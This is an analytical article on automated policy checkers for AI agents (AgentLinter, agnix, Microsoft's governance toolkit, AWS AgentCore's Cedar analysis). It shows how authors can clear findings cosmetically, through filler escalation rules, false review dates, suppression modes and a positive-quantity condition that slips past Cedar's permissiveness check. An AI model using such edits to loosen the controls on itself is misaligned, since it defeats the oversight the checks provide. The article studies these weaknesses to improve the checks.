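# Automated policy checkers for AI agents and compliance in form only

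## What agent policies contain and what automated checkers test

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files, querying databases or making payments. Organisations that use agents often write an agent policy, which states what the agents may, must and must not do. The policy can be prose that the model reads, or a set of rules that separate software enforces.

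A policy checker is software that tests an agent policy and reports each failure, called a finding. Most policy checkers are linters, which inspect the text against fixed rules without running anything. A team can also make the checker a gate, which means a change must pass the check before anyone can merge it into the shared files or deploy it.

An author can clear a finding with a substantive fix, which corrects the problem the check is meant to catch, or a cosmetic fix, which satisfies the check but leaves the problem in place. For example, if the finding is that a policy has no procedure for errors, the author can work out what the agent should do when a command fails, or can add an "Error handling" heading with an empty sentence beneath it. Nobody appears to have studied which kind of fix human authors choose when an agent-policy checker reports a problem. The direct evidence consists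 of the tools' own documentation, one academic study of 100 files and one company's scan of its customers' repositories, and it is enough to tell what an author has to do to pass.

### Prose instructions and enforced rules

For coding agents the policy is typically a text file in the project's folder, named AGENTS.md or, for Anthropic's Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. As dos Santos, Costa and colleagues explain in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent's software loads the file when a session starts and keeps it in the model's context, the text the model works from, throughout. These files mostly cover architecture, development rules and testing. An invented but typical extract:

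```
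## Testing
- Run the unit tests before each commit.
- If one test fails twice with the same error, stop and report it.

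## Limits
- Never edit generated files in /dist.
```

Such lines work only so far as the model follows them. With machine-enforced rules, a program intercepts each action the agent attempts and decides whether to let it through. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes an open-source package of this type, which accepts rules in YAML, a plain format for structured data, or in Rego or Cedar, two languages for access rules. Amazon uses Cedar too: AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets up rules on the refund amounts that an agent's refund tool may process. The YAML format, which Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* documents, looks like this:

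```yaml
- name: no-shell-in-production
  condition:
    field: tool_name
    operator: in
    value: [run_shell, execute_code]
  action: deny
  priority: 100
```

When the agent tries to call a tool, the engine compares the tool's name with the list and refuses the call if the name matches. Rules with higher priority numbers apply first. A rule's action can be `deny` or `block`, which both refuse the call, `allow`, which lets it through, or `audit`, which lets it through and logs it. If no rule matches, a default action applies.

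Few deployments keep all of this in one file. When Microsoft introduced a later specification for agent rules, it described controls spread across system prompts, application code, policy engines and other places. A checker that reads a single file therefore tests only part of what governs the agent.

### From file to finding

Suppose someone editing the rule above types `dney` instead of `deny`. The Microsoft blog post *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026) cites a typo like this as a reason to check policies early, because it can silently disable every deny rule and leave the agent unprotected until someone notices.

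The toolkit has a lint command that checks for such mistakes, and Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* page now lists it as `agt lint-policy`. The command parses the YAML file, confirms that it has a version, a name and a list of rules, and checks each operator and action in the rules against a fixed list of known ones. `dney` is not on the list, so the command prints an error and finishes with exit code 1, the conventional signal that a step has failed. An automated pipeline can then block the merge.

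*feat: add governance policy linter CLI command* (imran-siddique, 2026) lists eight checks. Five produce errors: missing required fields, invalid YAML, an unknown operator, an unknown action, and a priority that is not a whole number. Three produce warnings: an empty list of rules, outdated field names, and a pair of rules that allow and deny under the same condition. Warnings leave the exit code at 0 unless the team runs the command in strict mode, so a policy with no rules passes by default.

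Microsoft's *Tutorial 45* describes a related validator that runs on the developer's own machine at each commit, but only on files with "polic" in their names, so it misses a policy saved as `limits.yaml`. Microsoft's *Pre-Commit Hook Rollout Template* instead covers YAML files in a `policies` folder. mosiddi explains that the toolkit repeats the checks when a developer proposes a change to the shared project because developers can bypass the checks on their own machines, such as by editing directly on GitHub. In the recommended rollout, the checks only warn in the first week. Policy validation starts to block changes in the second week, and all other checks do so in the third.

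Instead of blocking a change, some checkers send findings to a dashboard that a team may not read, some turn them into a score, and some rewrite the file themselves.

### Two linters for prose policies

AgentLinter is a free, open-source linter that reads the Markdown files in an agent's workspace and scores them from 0 to 100 on eight weighted dimensions: clarity (20%), security (15%), runtime configuration, such as network exposure and access tokens (13%), structure (12%), completeness (12%), memory (10%), skill safety (10%), and consistency (8%). Memory covers how the agent carries work from one session to the next, and skills are add-on instruction files that an agent loads for particular tasks. Codacy, which sells code analysis and has built AgentLinter into its product, counts 102 patterns behind these scores. If the total is a weighted average, as the percentages suggest, a workspace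 whose files contradict one another could lose every consistency mark and still score 92.

AgentLinter suggests a fix for each finding, and its site invites users to apply the fixes, run the tool again and see their score rise. Each report shows a letter grade and a percentile rank, with a button for sharing it on X. A GitHub Action can run the linter on every proposed change. According to the site, the weights of the rules shift depending on which warnings users fix at once and which they ignore. The tool also replaces suggested fixes that few users accept, and patterns common among the agents with the highest AgentLinter scores become candidates for new rules. None of these signals comes from observing an agent at work.

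Much of agent-sh's *agnix* is more technical. Its 230 rules cover the formats that different products expect, including 53 for Claude Code and 16 for the code editor Cursor. In one sample finding, it reports an error in a skill file because the skill is named `Review-Code`, and skill names may use only lower-case letters and hyphens. A person would hardly notice the mistake, but a skill with a malformed field may never load, and the agent's software gives no warning.

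agnix can also make the repairs. It ranks each available fix by confidence and, in its ordinary fixing mode, applies those of high and medium confidence. A safer mode applies only the high-confidence ones, an "unsafe" mode applies all of them, and a preview shows the edits first. In the fixing modes the finding can disappear without the author having thought about it at all, which is harmless for a capital letter and less obviously so for an instruction.

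### What the checks inspect

How much a pass means depends on what the check examines. Many checks test only whether something is present. AgentLinter, for example, warns when a workspace has no workflow for recovering from errors. The simplest check of this type is the basic mode of `agt verify`, another command in Microsoft's toolkit. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation*, it tries to import ten software components, one for each risk on a list from the security organisation OWASP, and grades the share it finds, from A for 90% or more down to F for less than 60%. The tutorial suggests blocking deployment on a D or an F. Its sample pipeline installs the toolkit just before running the command, so the grade there shows little more than that the installation succeeded. A separate evidence mode requires a record from the running deployment of which policies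 it loaded, whether they deny anything, which tools the agent has and where the logs go.

Other checks search for words or patterns. agnix flags the phrase "Be helpful and accurate" as a generic instruction. AgentLinter has 16 patterns for secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. Many of these keys begin with a fixed prefix, which makes them easy to match. Checks of numeric thresholds are just as mechanical. For example, AgentLinter requires access tokens to have at least 32 characters.

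Some checks test a logical property, a relation that must hold between parts of the policy whatever their wording. The linter in *agent-policy 0.6.0*, a tool that generates policy files for coding agents, reports an error when the same path is listed as both editable and protected. Microsoft's lint command flags rules that allow and deny under the same condition. An automated reviewer commenting on imran-siddique's code pointed out that this check covers only those two actions and only identical conditions. If one rule allowed requests above 1,000 tokens and another denied those above 2,000, the check would not report the overlap.

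The sample production policy in Microsoft's own tutorial, named "strict", denies by default. It also has a low-priority rule that audits every call to a named tool, and the tutorial defines auditing as permitting the call. If the engine behaves as the tutorial describes and applies the highest-priority matching rule, the default denial never applies to such calls. An agent that stayed within the policy's numeric limits could then use any tool except the two that the policy blocks by name. Every field in the file is valid, and none of the lint command's eight checks tests the combined effect of the rules. Amazon's logical analysis of access rules is meant to answer questions of this type.

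The remaining method is to ask a language model to judge properties of prose, such as meaning, that fixed patterns and line counts cannot capture. Dos Santos and colleagues gave the model a definition of one fault at a time, sometimes with examples, and told it to return either the offending lines or a statement that there were none. The model also makes mistakes, some of which their study measured.

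### How often policies fail the checks

dos Santos and colleagues set out to catalogue "smells" in agent configuration files, a programmers' word for signs of a likely problem. They searched Google for articles on good and bad practice in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, went through the first 30 results and kept 14, six of them from well-known companies such as Anthropic and GitHub. From these they took every sentence describing a practice to avoid and grouped the sentences into six smells. They dropped a seventh candidate, exposed secret keys, because it is not specific to coding agents. A search of 383 pull requests (proposed changes, with the discussion around them) turned up no further smells.

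They then tested 100 files, 39 AGENTS.md and 61 CLAUDE.md, from the most popular GitHub projects that had such a file. They checked for two smells with simple numeric tests and for the other four with a Gemini model. The first author reviewed each of the model's detections by hand.

| Smell | What it means | Test | Files flagged | Real on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Repeats style rules that other tools already enforce | Language model | 62 | 58 |
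| Context bloat | The file is too long | 200 lines or more | 42 | no review |
| Skill leakage | Includes specialised instructions that few tasks need | Language model | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions contradict each other | Language model | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody revised an automatically generated file | Only one commit | 24 | no review |
| Blind reference | Points to a document without explaining its use | Language model | 16 | 14 |

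Only nine files were free of smells. The study's percentages for the three most common smells (62%, 42% and 35%) are raw detections. The review lowers the figure for lint leakage slightly and the figure for contradictions much more, because 12 of the 28 contradictions detected were false positives. The review covered only what the model had flagged, so the number of smells the model missed is unknown.

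The numeric tests are loose proxies. The limit of 200 lines comes from Anthropic's documentation, which advises staying below it because longer files use more context and reduce adherence. This seems a sensible rule of thumb, and the longest file in the sample, at 1,477 lines, included product documentation that an agent hardly needs in every session. But the test treats the limit as a strict cutoff, so a file of 200 lines fails while one of 199 passes. The test for init fossilization is even looser, because a single commit does not show that a command generated the file or that its contents are out of date. However, all 24 projects kept changing after the file appeared, two of them through more than 1,500 commits, and it would be surprising if none of that work had required a new instruction.

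All six smells rest on practitioners' advice. The study did not measure whether files without them make agents behave better.

Codacy's *We Scanned 34,266 Repos* reports a much larger count. The company ran AgentLinter on those repositories, which belonged to 1,353 organisations, and got findings in 1,604 of them, across 354 organisations. More than 13,000 findings concerned clarity, including over 7,700 undefined terms. Nearly 5,000 concerned missing "escape hatches", instructions for what the agent should do when something goes wrong. About 1,150 were security findings, including 449 dangerous command permissions, 437 risks of exposing personal data and 21 hardcoded secrets.

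Codacy sells the service that performs these scans, and the article ends by inviting readers to use it. Its headline figure, one organisation in four, is accurate but hard to interpret. The article doesn't give the number of repositories that contain an agent policy, so the 4.7% with findings could be a small share of the policies or nearly all of them. It also doesn't report a manual review. If AgentLinter's contradiction findings are nearly as unreliable as the language model's were in the academic study, the true number of duplicate and contradictory instructions is lower than the roughly 2,000 that Codacy reports. Other problems may be undercounted. Codacy has explained elsewhere that its product can attach a finding only to a particular file, so it discards findings that apply to a whole workspace, such as missing guidance on priorities.

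According to AgentLinter's site, which gives no source, one workspace in five has exposed credentials. Codacy ran the same tool and found 21 hardcoded secrets. Even if each was in a different repository, that is barely 1% of the repositories with findings. Local workspaces may well hold keys that never reach a shared repository, but such keys would have to be very common to explain a gap this large.

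### What the checks catch well

A linter is the right tool for catching leaked keys, however rare they are. Keys have a distinctive pattern, the harm from a leak does not depend on anyone's opinion of good prose, and a human reviewer may miss a key in a file that looks like documentation. A linter is also suited to catching broken syntax, such as a misspelt action or a malformed skill name. These have one correct form, the software that reads them may fail silently, and the check takes almost no effort to run on every change.

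A program can check structured rules for contradictions exactly, within the limits already described. Detecting contradictions in prose is less reliable, but it can still find clear mistakes in the policy. One file in the academic study told the agent to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, to create them in `packages/components`. No agent can obey both instructions, and an author shown the two lines together will probably be glad to know about the conflict.

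Sources agree much less on what makes an instruction good. AgentLinter and agnix both object to telling an agent to be helpful, but AgentLinter recommends specifying length, tone and format, while agnix recommends deleting the line. Codacy recommends replacing "Format code properly" with an instruction to use two-space indentation in TypeScript files, but dos Santos and colleagues use a style guide that opens with two-space indentation as their example of lint leakage, the most common smell in their sample. An author who fixes a clarity problem flagged by one checker can therefore trigger a finding from another.

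## How an edit can clear a finding and leave the problem in place

An author can clear a finding by changing only the part of the policy that the check inspects, which is often as small as a heading, a date, a tool's name or one logical property of a rule. The rest of the policy and the agent's behaviour can stay the same. The documentation of existing checkers shows that such edits are possible. The theory of why people would make them comes from research on exams, credit scoring and similar tests, so it applies to policy checkers by analogy.

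### Edits that satisfy the check

The most obvious cosmetic fix is filler in a required section. Securight's *Agent Policy Linter* describes a checker for YAML policies that reports an error if an agent may delete data and the policy has no escalation rule. An escalation rule passes a decision to a person or a supervising agent, but an author can clear the error with a rule that reaches neither. In the extracts below, a minus marks a removed line and a plus marks an added one.

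```diff
-escalation_rules: []
+escalation_rules:
+  - trigger: record_deletion
+    action: require_human_approval
+    target: old-team@example.com
```

The rule has a trigger, an action and a target, but the team behind the address no longer exists and nobody will answer.

The same linter warns when more than 90 days have passed since the last review of a policy. Its sample output reports a review 178 days old. The linter can read only the date, so typing today's date clears the warning whether or not anyone has looked at the policy:

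```diff
-last_reviewed: "2025-09-10"
+last_reviewed: "2026-03-07"
```

The academic study of 100 files used a similar test for files that nobody had revised since a command generated them. Any second commit clears the finding, even one that only corrects a comma.

An asterisk in the list of allowed tools gives an agent every tool, and Securight's linter treats it as a critical error. The error message tells the author to list each permitted tool. An author whose agent can reach four tools may do exactly that (the extract omits the timeouts and retry limits that the linter also requires):

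```diff
 allowed_tools:
-  - {name: "*", permissions: [read, write, execute]}
+  - {name: customer_db, permissions: [read, write, execute]}
+  - {name: send_email, permissions: [read, write, execute]}
+  - {name: payments, permissions: [read, write, execute]}
+  - {name: shell, permissions: [read, write, execute]}
```

After the edit, the agent can still do everything it could do before. The edit does prevent the agent from automatically gaining access to a fifth tool that someone adds later. According to Securight, the linter also compares an agent's tools with its stated purpose to detect excess access. That might catch the edit, but the documentation doesn't explain how the comparison works.

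Some checks accept a risky setting if the author justifies it. Securight's linter flags agents with admin or root access unless the policy contains an override with a justification. Software can easily confirm that a justification exists, but it has much more trouble confirming that the justification is true. With an invented field name, the edit could be:

```diff
 max_permissions: admin
+override_justification: "Required for business operations."
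```

An author can also move text to a place that the checker does not read. Suppose a CLAUDE.md file has 240 lines and the checker's limit is 200:

```diff
-(60 lines of deployment rules)
+At the start of every session, read docs/deployment.md.
```

The file now has 181 lines and passes the check. The agent still reads the same 60 lines in every session, so its context is no shorter. If the new line told the agent to read the rules only before a deployment, the same move would fix the problem.

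Text can also fall outside a checker's scope by accident. Securight offers a sample script that runs the linter on a developer's machine before each commit, but only on changed files whose path contains `policy`. Securight's own examples keep policies in a folder called `policies`, which does not contain that string. The script would therefore skip `policies/data-pipeline-agent.yaml`, the file in the sample output, although Securight's separate check on proposed changes covers the folder.

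Deleting the flagged clause is quicker than any of these. AgentLinter reports undefined terms, and "unusual" could well be one in this line:

```diff
-Ask a manager before issuing an unusual refund.
```

Defining the word, for instance as any refund above $200, would fix the problem. Deleting the sentence would also clear the finding, but it may remove the only restriction on refunds.

Finally, the author can suppress the finding. In AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, this takes one setting:

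```diff
-"validationMode": "FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS"
+"validationMode": "IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS"
```

AWS's *CreatePolicy* explains that the default mode blocks any policy with a finding, while the other mode runs the same analysis but creates the policy anyway. AWS advises authors to ignore findings only when they understand and accept them. Because the mode applies to every finding on the policy, an author who uses it to dismiss one finding for a good reason also dismisses the rest.

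AgentCore also has a mode, described in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, that evaluates a policy on every request and records the result but never acts on it. This is a sensible way to try out a rule before enforcing it, but a rule against large refunds left in this mode will pass an organisation's own check if that check only tests whether the rule exists. In AWS's sample listing, such a policy has the status `ACTIVE`, and only a separate field shows that it isn't enforced.

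Whether an edit is cosmetic can depend on facts outside the file. In one of Securight's examples, the linter rejects an agent that has the data classification `public` but can read highly protected patient records. The version that Securight presents as valid changes the classification to `highly_protected` and keeps the same access. If the agent works for a hospital's clinicians, the old label was wrong and the edit corrects it. If the agent answers questions from the public, the edit gives official approval to the access that the check was supposed to prevent. Similarly, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models how people respond to automated tests without sorting the things they can change into genuine and fake ones beforehand. In that model, what counts as manipulation depends on the test in use.

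### How Cedar Analysis turns a rule into a formula

Adding filler or updating dates doesn't clear a finding from a check that analyses what a rule permits, such as Amazon's check for AgentCore. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each call from an agent to a tool and evaluates it against rules written in Cedar. The gateway allows a call only if a `permit` rule applies to it and no `forbid` rule does.

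Cedar Analysis tests these rules for logical errors when someone writes them or attaches them to a gateway. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule for bulk discounts. In shortened form, its condition is:

```
orderQuantity >= 100 || orderQuantity < 100 || customer_tier == "Platinum"
```

The symbol `||` means "or". Every number is either at least 100 or below 100, so the rule allows every discount and the part about platinum customers has no effect.

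A person can see this in a short rule but may miss it in a long one. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, explains how software can find it reliably. A compiler first translates the rule into a logical formula in which each detail of the request is an unknown. Here the unknowns are the quantity, *n*, and the customer's tier. To test whether the rule allows everything, the analysis looks for a request that the rule would refuse, so it takes the opposite of the formula:

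```
n < 100  and  n >= 100  and  tier is not "Platinum"
```

The software passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. No number is both below 100 and at least 100, so the solver finds no such values, and the analysis reports that the rule always allows the action. If the solver did find values, the software would convert them into a concrete request that the rule denies.

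The test for rules that allow nothing works the same way but without reversing the formula. In another AWS example, a refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, because the author typed `&&` ("and") instead of `||` ("or"). No customer has both tiers, so no request can satisfy the rule.

Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. Each query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes, such as redundant rules, in three of the eight. Torlak also gave computer-checked proofs that the analyses are sound and complete. Soundness means that if the analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every well-formed request. Completeness means that if the analysis reports that a property fails, a real counterexample exists. Both proofs assume that the solver is correct.

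These guarantees apply only to the exact property under test. A rule that refuses even one conceivable request does not allow everything, however unlikely that request is. Suppose the author of the discount rule replaces the condition with this one, which is not from AWS:

```diff
-orderQuantity >= 100 || orderQuantity < 100 || customer_tier == "Platinum"
+orderQuantity > 0
```

The solver now looks for a quantity of zero or less. According to Cedar's documentation, its whole-number type, Long, ranges from about −9.2 quintillion to 9.2 quintillion, so 0 and −1 are both valid. AWS's *Schema constraints* confirms that AgentCore converts a tool's integer inputs to Long. AgentCore converts inputs declared as `number` to Cedar's Decimal type, which also includes negative values. The solver therefore finds a request that the rule refuses, so the rule no longer counts as always allowing the action.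 But every real order has a quantity above zero and still gets the discount.

The tool's own description may give the author no formal way to tell the analysis that quantities are always positive. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal blog, lists what an author can declare about each input when the tool is a Lambda function, a small program hosted by Amazon. The list covers the input's type, description and internal structure, but not a minimum value.

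Nobody seems to have published a test of this particular edit, and AgentCore could apply further checks that AWS does not document. A developer's lab notes, chaosreload's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战* (2026), describe a similar case. AgentCore rejected a `permit` rule with no conditions as "Overly Permissive" but accepted a rule that allowed refunds below $1,000, which then allowed a refund of −$100. Requiring the amount to be above zero would substantively fix the refund rule, since a negative refund could mean charging the customer, but the same requirement is cosmetic in the discount rule.

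AWS's example of a properly restricted discount rule requires platinum status and an order of at least 50 items, and excludes limited editions and seasonal specials. To write it, someone has to know which customers the company wants to reward, and the solver cannot supply that information.

### What each fix costs the author

A simple model shows when a cosmetic fix is in the author's interest. Let *c_s* be the cost of the substantive fix and *c_h* the cost of the cosmetic one. Let *b* be the benefit that the author personally gets from a real fix, *q* the chance that someone detects a cosmetic fix, and *L* the author's loss if that happens. The net cost of the substantive fix is *c_s* − *b*. The expected cost of the cosmetic fix is *c_h* + *qL*. The cosmetic fix is therefore cheaper when:

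```
q < (c_s − c_h − b) / L
```

Suppose a checker reports that a refund agent has no procedure for failed payments. The author would need 6 hours to work out a procedure with the finance team and test it, but only 0.1 hours to write a paragraph of filler. A real procedure would save the author 1 hour of trouble later. If a reviewer catches the filler, the author loses 20 hours to rework and closer supervision. An author who thinks the chance of detection is below (6 − 0.1 − 1) / 20, or 24.5%, would therefore expect to save time by writing filler.

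The benefit *b* is small here because most of the value of a good procedure goes to other people, such as customers and the staff who handle complaints. An author who had to deal with every failed payment personally might save 6 hours with one. The threshold would then be negative, so the real fix would take the author less time overall even with no chance of detection.

Organisations can also make the real fix easier. If the finance team had a tested procedure ready to adapt, the real fix might take 2 hours, and the threshold would fall to 4.5%. To get the same result with penalties alone, the organisation would have to raise the loss from 20 hours to about 109. I would not read much into the exact numbers, but reducing the work can evidently do as much as a very large penalty.

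 The figures are invented, so only the direction of these comparisons carries over to real teams.

The model assumes that a check can be satisfied with little effort. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when an evaluator can prevent this by changing how a test rewards people. In its main example, a teacher grades students on an exam and on homework. Studying improves both results, while cheating on the exam or copying homework improves only one.

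Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both the exam and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the exam, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If only the exam counts, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 3 points and an hour of study raises it by 2. If the exam and the homework count equally, an hour of study still raises the grade by 2 points, but an hour of cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5.

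Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. A student who splits an hour evenly between them gains 2.5 points on each result, which beats an hour of study whatever weights the teacher uses. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more complicated formula would not help, because whenever some rule that rewards higher results can induce the effort the evaluator wants, a weighted sum can too.

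If filler raises each dimension of AgentLinter's score with less effort than real work does, no choice of weights will make real work the easier way to raise the overall score, so the checks would have to change. Keeping the rules secret is not a dependable alternative because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, people can work out the rules from the decisions, and secrecy gives insiders an advantage.

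Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, people who want to pass a test can manipulate their score, improve their real qualifications or do nothing. Improving takes more effort than manipulating but tends to raise the score further. An organisation that anticipates manipulation sets a stricter pass mark, and more people then choose to improve because manipulation is less likely to help them pass.

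This result depends on real improvement raising the score more than a superficial change does. Many policy checks don't meet that condition, since filler under an "Error handling" heading can clear a finding as surely as a working procedure. When both options have the same effect, people in the model choose the one that takes less effort. Requiring at least 100 words under the heading would be stricter, but the filler would take only a few more minutes to write.

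### What a pass is worth

Cosmetic fixes also change what other people can infer from a pass. Suppose 600 of 1,000 policies are sound, and a check passes 95% of the sound policies and 20% of the unsound ones. Then 570 sound and 80 unsound policies pass, so 87.7% of the 650 that pass are sound.

The other 350 authors now edit their policies until the policies pass. Thirty of those policies were already sound and stay sound. Of the 320 unsound ones, half get a substantive fix and half get a cosmetic one.

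| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Sound policies | 600 | 760 |
| Policies that pass | 650 | 1,000 |
| Unsound policies that pass | 80 | 240 |
| Share of passing policies that are sound | 87.7% | 76% |

The check has led to 160 more sound policies, but a pass is now weaker evidence that a policy is sound. Before the editing, a pass raised the probability that a policy was sound from 60% to 87.7%. Now every policy passes, so a pass leaves that probability at the overall rate of 76%. For a pass to indicate soundness as reliably as before, about 87% of the unsound policies that failed would need substantive fixes.

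Whether the edits make the organisation safer depends on what would have happened without them. If the organisation would have deployed all 1,000 agents anyway, the number running under unsound policies falls from 400 to 240. If the check would have blocked agents with failing policies, the number rises from 80 to 240. Assuming all unsound policies are equally dangerous, the edits reduce risk in the first case and triple it in the second.

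### Goodhart's law

The loss of information in this example is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which it can happen, and all four can affect policy checks:

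- **Regressional:** the measure differs from the goal, so selecting for the measure also selects for the difference. The 80 unsound policies that passed before anyone edited them are an example.
- **Extremal:** the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme values. Cutting a file from 400 lines to 150 may help an agent, but cutting it to five probably removes instructions that the agent needs.
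- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together without the measure causing the goal. Careful teams may tend to write error procedures and also to test their agents, but adding an "Error handling" heading does not make a team careful.
- **Adversarial:** someone deliberately games the measure, for example with a justification that the author knows to be false.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which pursuing the measure keeps helping.

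The editing in the example produced more sound policies, even though a pass lost its value as evidence. It could easily have done harm instead. Suppose all 350 authors had deleted whatever the checker flagged, and that this fixed none of the unsound policies and removed a necessary clause from each of the 30 sound ones. The number of sound policies would have fallen from 600 to 570, while the pass rate would have risen from 65% to 100%.

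El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome of pushing a measure higher depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such large discrepancies are fairly common, the highest scores come mostly from them and not from real quality. The proof concerns a measure that can keep rising, so it applies only loosely to a pass-or-fail check.

### Evasion, mistakes and disagreement

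In the cost model, an author who makes a cosmetic fix knows that the problem remains and decides to hide it. But an author can also make the same edit honestly, for other reasons.

One cause is that the author misunderstands the finding. The message about the asterisk tells authors to list each permitted tool, and an author who lists every tool has followed it literally. The refund rule that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum can lead to a similar mistake. Deleting the Platinum line clears the finding, because Gold customers can now get refunds, but the rule still refuses the Platinum customers its author meant to include. A higher penalty would not help an author who believes the problem is fixed, but a message that explained the purpose of the check might.

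Haste can also lead to this kind of edit. An author with a deployment due in an hour may update the review date now and intend to do the review next week. In the model, a deadline makes the substantive fix harder, so the remedy is to allow time for it or let the team deploy with a recorded exception.

Sometimes a finding is accurate but there is nothing to fix. A rule that lets every customer look up a shop's opening hours does allow every request, so Cedar Analysis would be correct to report it, but the rule's author would be right to leave it unchanged. Suppressing the finding is not a cosmetic fix in this case, because it leaves no problem in place. It is also more honest than adding a meaningless condition to pass the check, since the suppression setting shows that someone chose to ignore a finding.

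These motives are hard to tell apart from the edit alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who divides test preparation into seven types. Supporters of high-stakes tests want to see three of them: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Cheating is at the other end, and between them are reallocation, alignment and coaching, which may or may not help students learn. Many of the edits that policy checkers prompt probably belong in that middle range. An author who replaces an asterisk with a list of every tool may be evading the check, may have misread the message, or may have reviewed the list and concluded that the agent needs them all.

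## What research on law and auditing says about compliance in form only

Lawyers, accountants and sociologists studied edits of this kind in tax returns and company accounts long before anyone wrote a policy for an AI agent, so nearly all of their evidence applies to policy checkers by analogy. Studies of a New York law on hiring algorithms and of the EU's AI Act are more relevant because they concern rules about AI, but the people studied were responding to a law, not a linter. The difference matters because a judge or tax inspector, unlike a linter, can interpret a rule, negotiate over it and change their mind.

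### How precise rules help people avoid them

McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, writes that people may respond to a tax bill by paying willingly, paying while complaining, or illegally hiding their income. People with enough money or expertise can also rearrange their affairs so that the law's wording no longer covers them. McBarnet calls this creative compliance, which satisfies the letter of a law but defeats the policy behind it. McBarnet bases this account on interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and businesspeople, and part of it comes from joint research with Christopher Whelan on company accounts.

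One device from that research, the "orphan subsidiary", was common in Britain in the 1980s. Company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' profits and debts in its own group accounts, so that investors could see everything it controlled. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. Suppose A wanted to borrow heavily for a risky takeover without showing the debt. It could proceed like this:

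1. A sets up B with two classes of shares, half of them ordinary shares and half preference shares.
2. A takes the ordinary shares and its bank takes the preference shares. A now owns exactly half of B, which is not more than half.
3. A and the bank each appoint half the directors, so A does not control the composition of the board.
4. Each of A's directors gets two votes and each of the bank's directors gets one. With two directors on each side, A wins every vote by four to two.

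B then borrows the money. A controls B completely, but B's debts do not appear in A's group accounts. According to McBarnet, well-known companies routinely used devices like this, and the flattering accounts affected share prices, managers' pay and how much a company could borrow.

A's lawyers could tell exactly what to avoid from the phrases "more than half" and "composition of the board". When one precise rule replaces another, people often just switch to something the new rule doesn't cover. British financial firms, for example, used to pay bonuses in shares because shares were not subject to national insurance, a tax on wages. When Parliament extended the tax to commodities traded on a recognised exchange, firms began paying in fine wine, which is not traded on one.

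Strictly enforcing the letter of the law can even give companies a new way to avoid its purpose. In 1981 prosecutors won a case against directors for including in their group accounts a company they did not yet fully own. The directors had argued that they controlled it in substance. After the verdict, the government stated that companies must keep strictly to the legal definitions. Companies with orphan subsidiaries then cited the case as proof that the law required them to keep those subsidiaries out of their accounts.

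People can use a linter's rules as a recipe in almost the same way as legal rules, and the linter makes this easier. British tax officials often received requests for informal advice on "hypothetical" transactions and were reluctant to give it. A linter in effect gives a free advance ruling on every draft, as often as the writer likes. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) mathematically models a similar problem in government, where officials use AI to make decisions and a fixed procedure sorts those decisions into "pass" and "flag". In the model, the more stable and reusable the criteria are, the more easily a later government acting in bad faith can learn where the boundary lies. Once the procedure deters blatant violations, further standardisation can increase the risk. This result is theoretical and has not been tested against data. People who write agent policies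 often don't need to probe for the boundary, because the rules of open-source linters are public.

A company that avoids a law needs a legal argument that might survive in court, often supported by a senior lawyer's opinion, but a policy author needs no argument because a linter cannot consider one. Some cosmetic fixes are therefore cruder than anything McBarnet describes. The orphan subsidiary did fall outside the legal definition, whereas an author who enters today's date as the last review without reviewing anything makes a false statement. In McBarnet's terms, that is ordinary non-compliance that the checker cannot detect. Replacing an asterisk with a list of every tool is closer to creative compliance, since every line of the list is true.

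### Broad principles and fair notice

The usual legal remedy is to write the rule more broadly. British accounting regulators issued a standard, FRS5, that required companies to report the substance of their transactions and not only their legal form. Parliament widened the definition of a subsidiary to cover any business that the parent had an interest in and actually controlled. Some principles also override specific rules. British company accounts must give "a true and fair view", even if the directors have to depart from a detailed requirement to do so, and Australia has a general rule against tax avoidance.

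Any of these would seem to rule out the orphan subsidiary, because a regulator only has to ask whether A controls B. Critics object that people cannot tell in advance what a broad principle forbids. When British courts began to look past the legal form of tax schemes, professional bodies complained of uncertainty, retrospective penalties and arbitrary power for officials. Tax avoiders have an obvious interest in making this complaint, but someone planning an honest transaction also needs to know how much tax it will incur. McBarnet accepts that the uncertainty is a real concern, but replies that regulators turned to principles only because people had abused the precise rules. The argument was slow to settle, and FRS5 went through four drafts over nine years.

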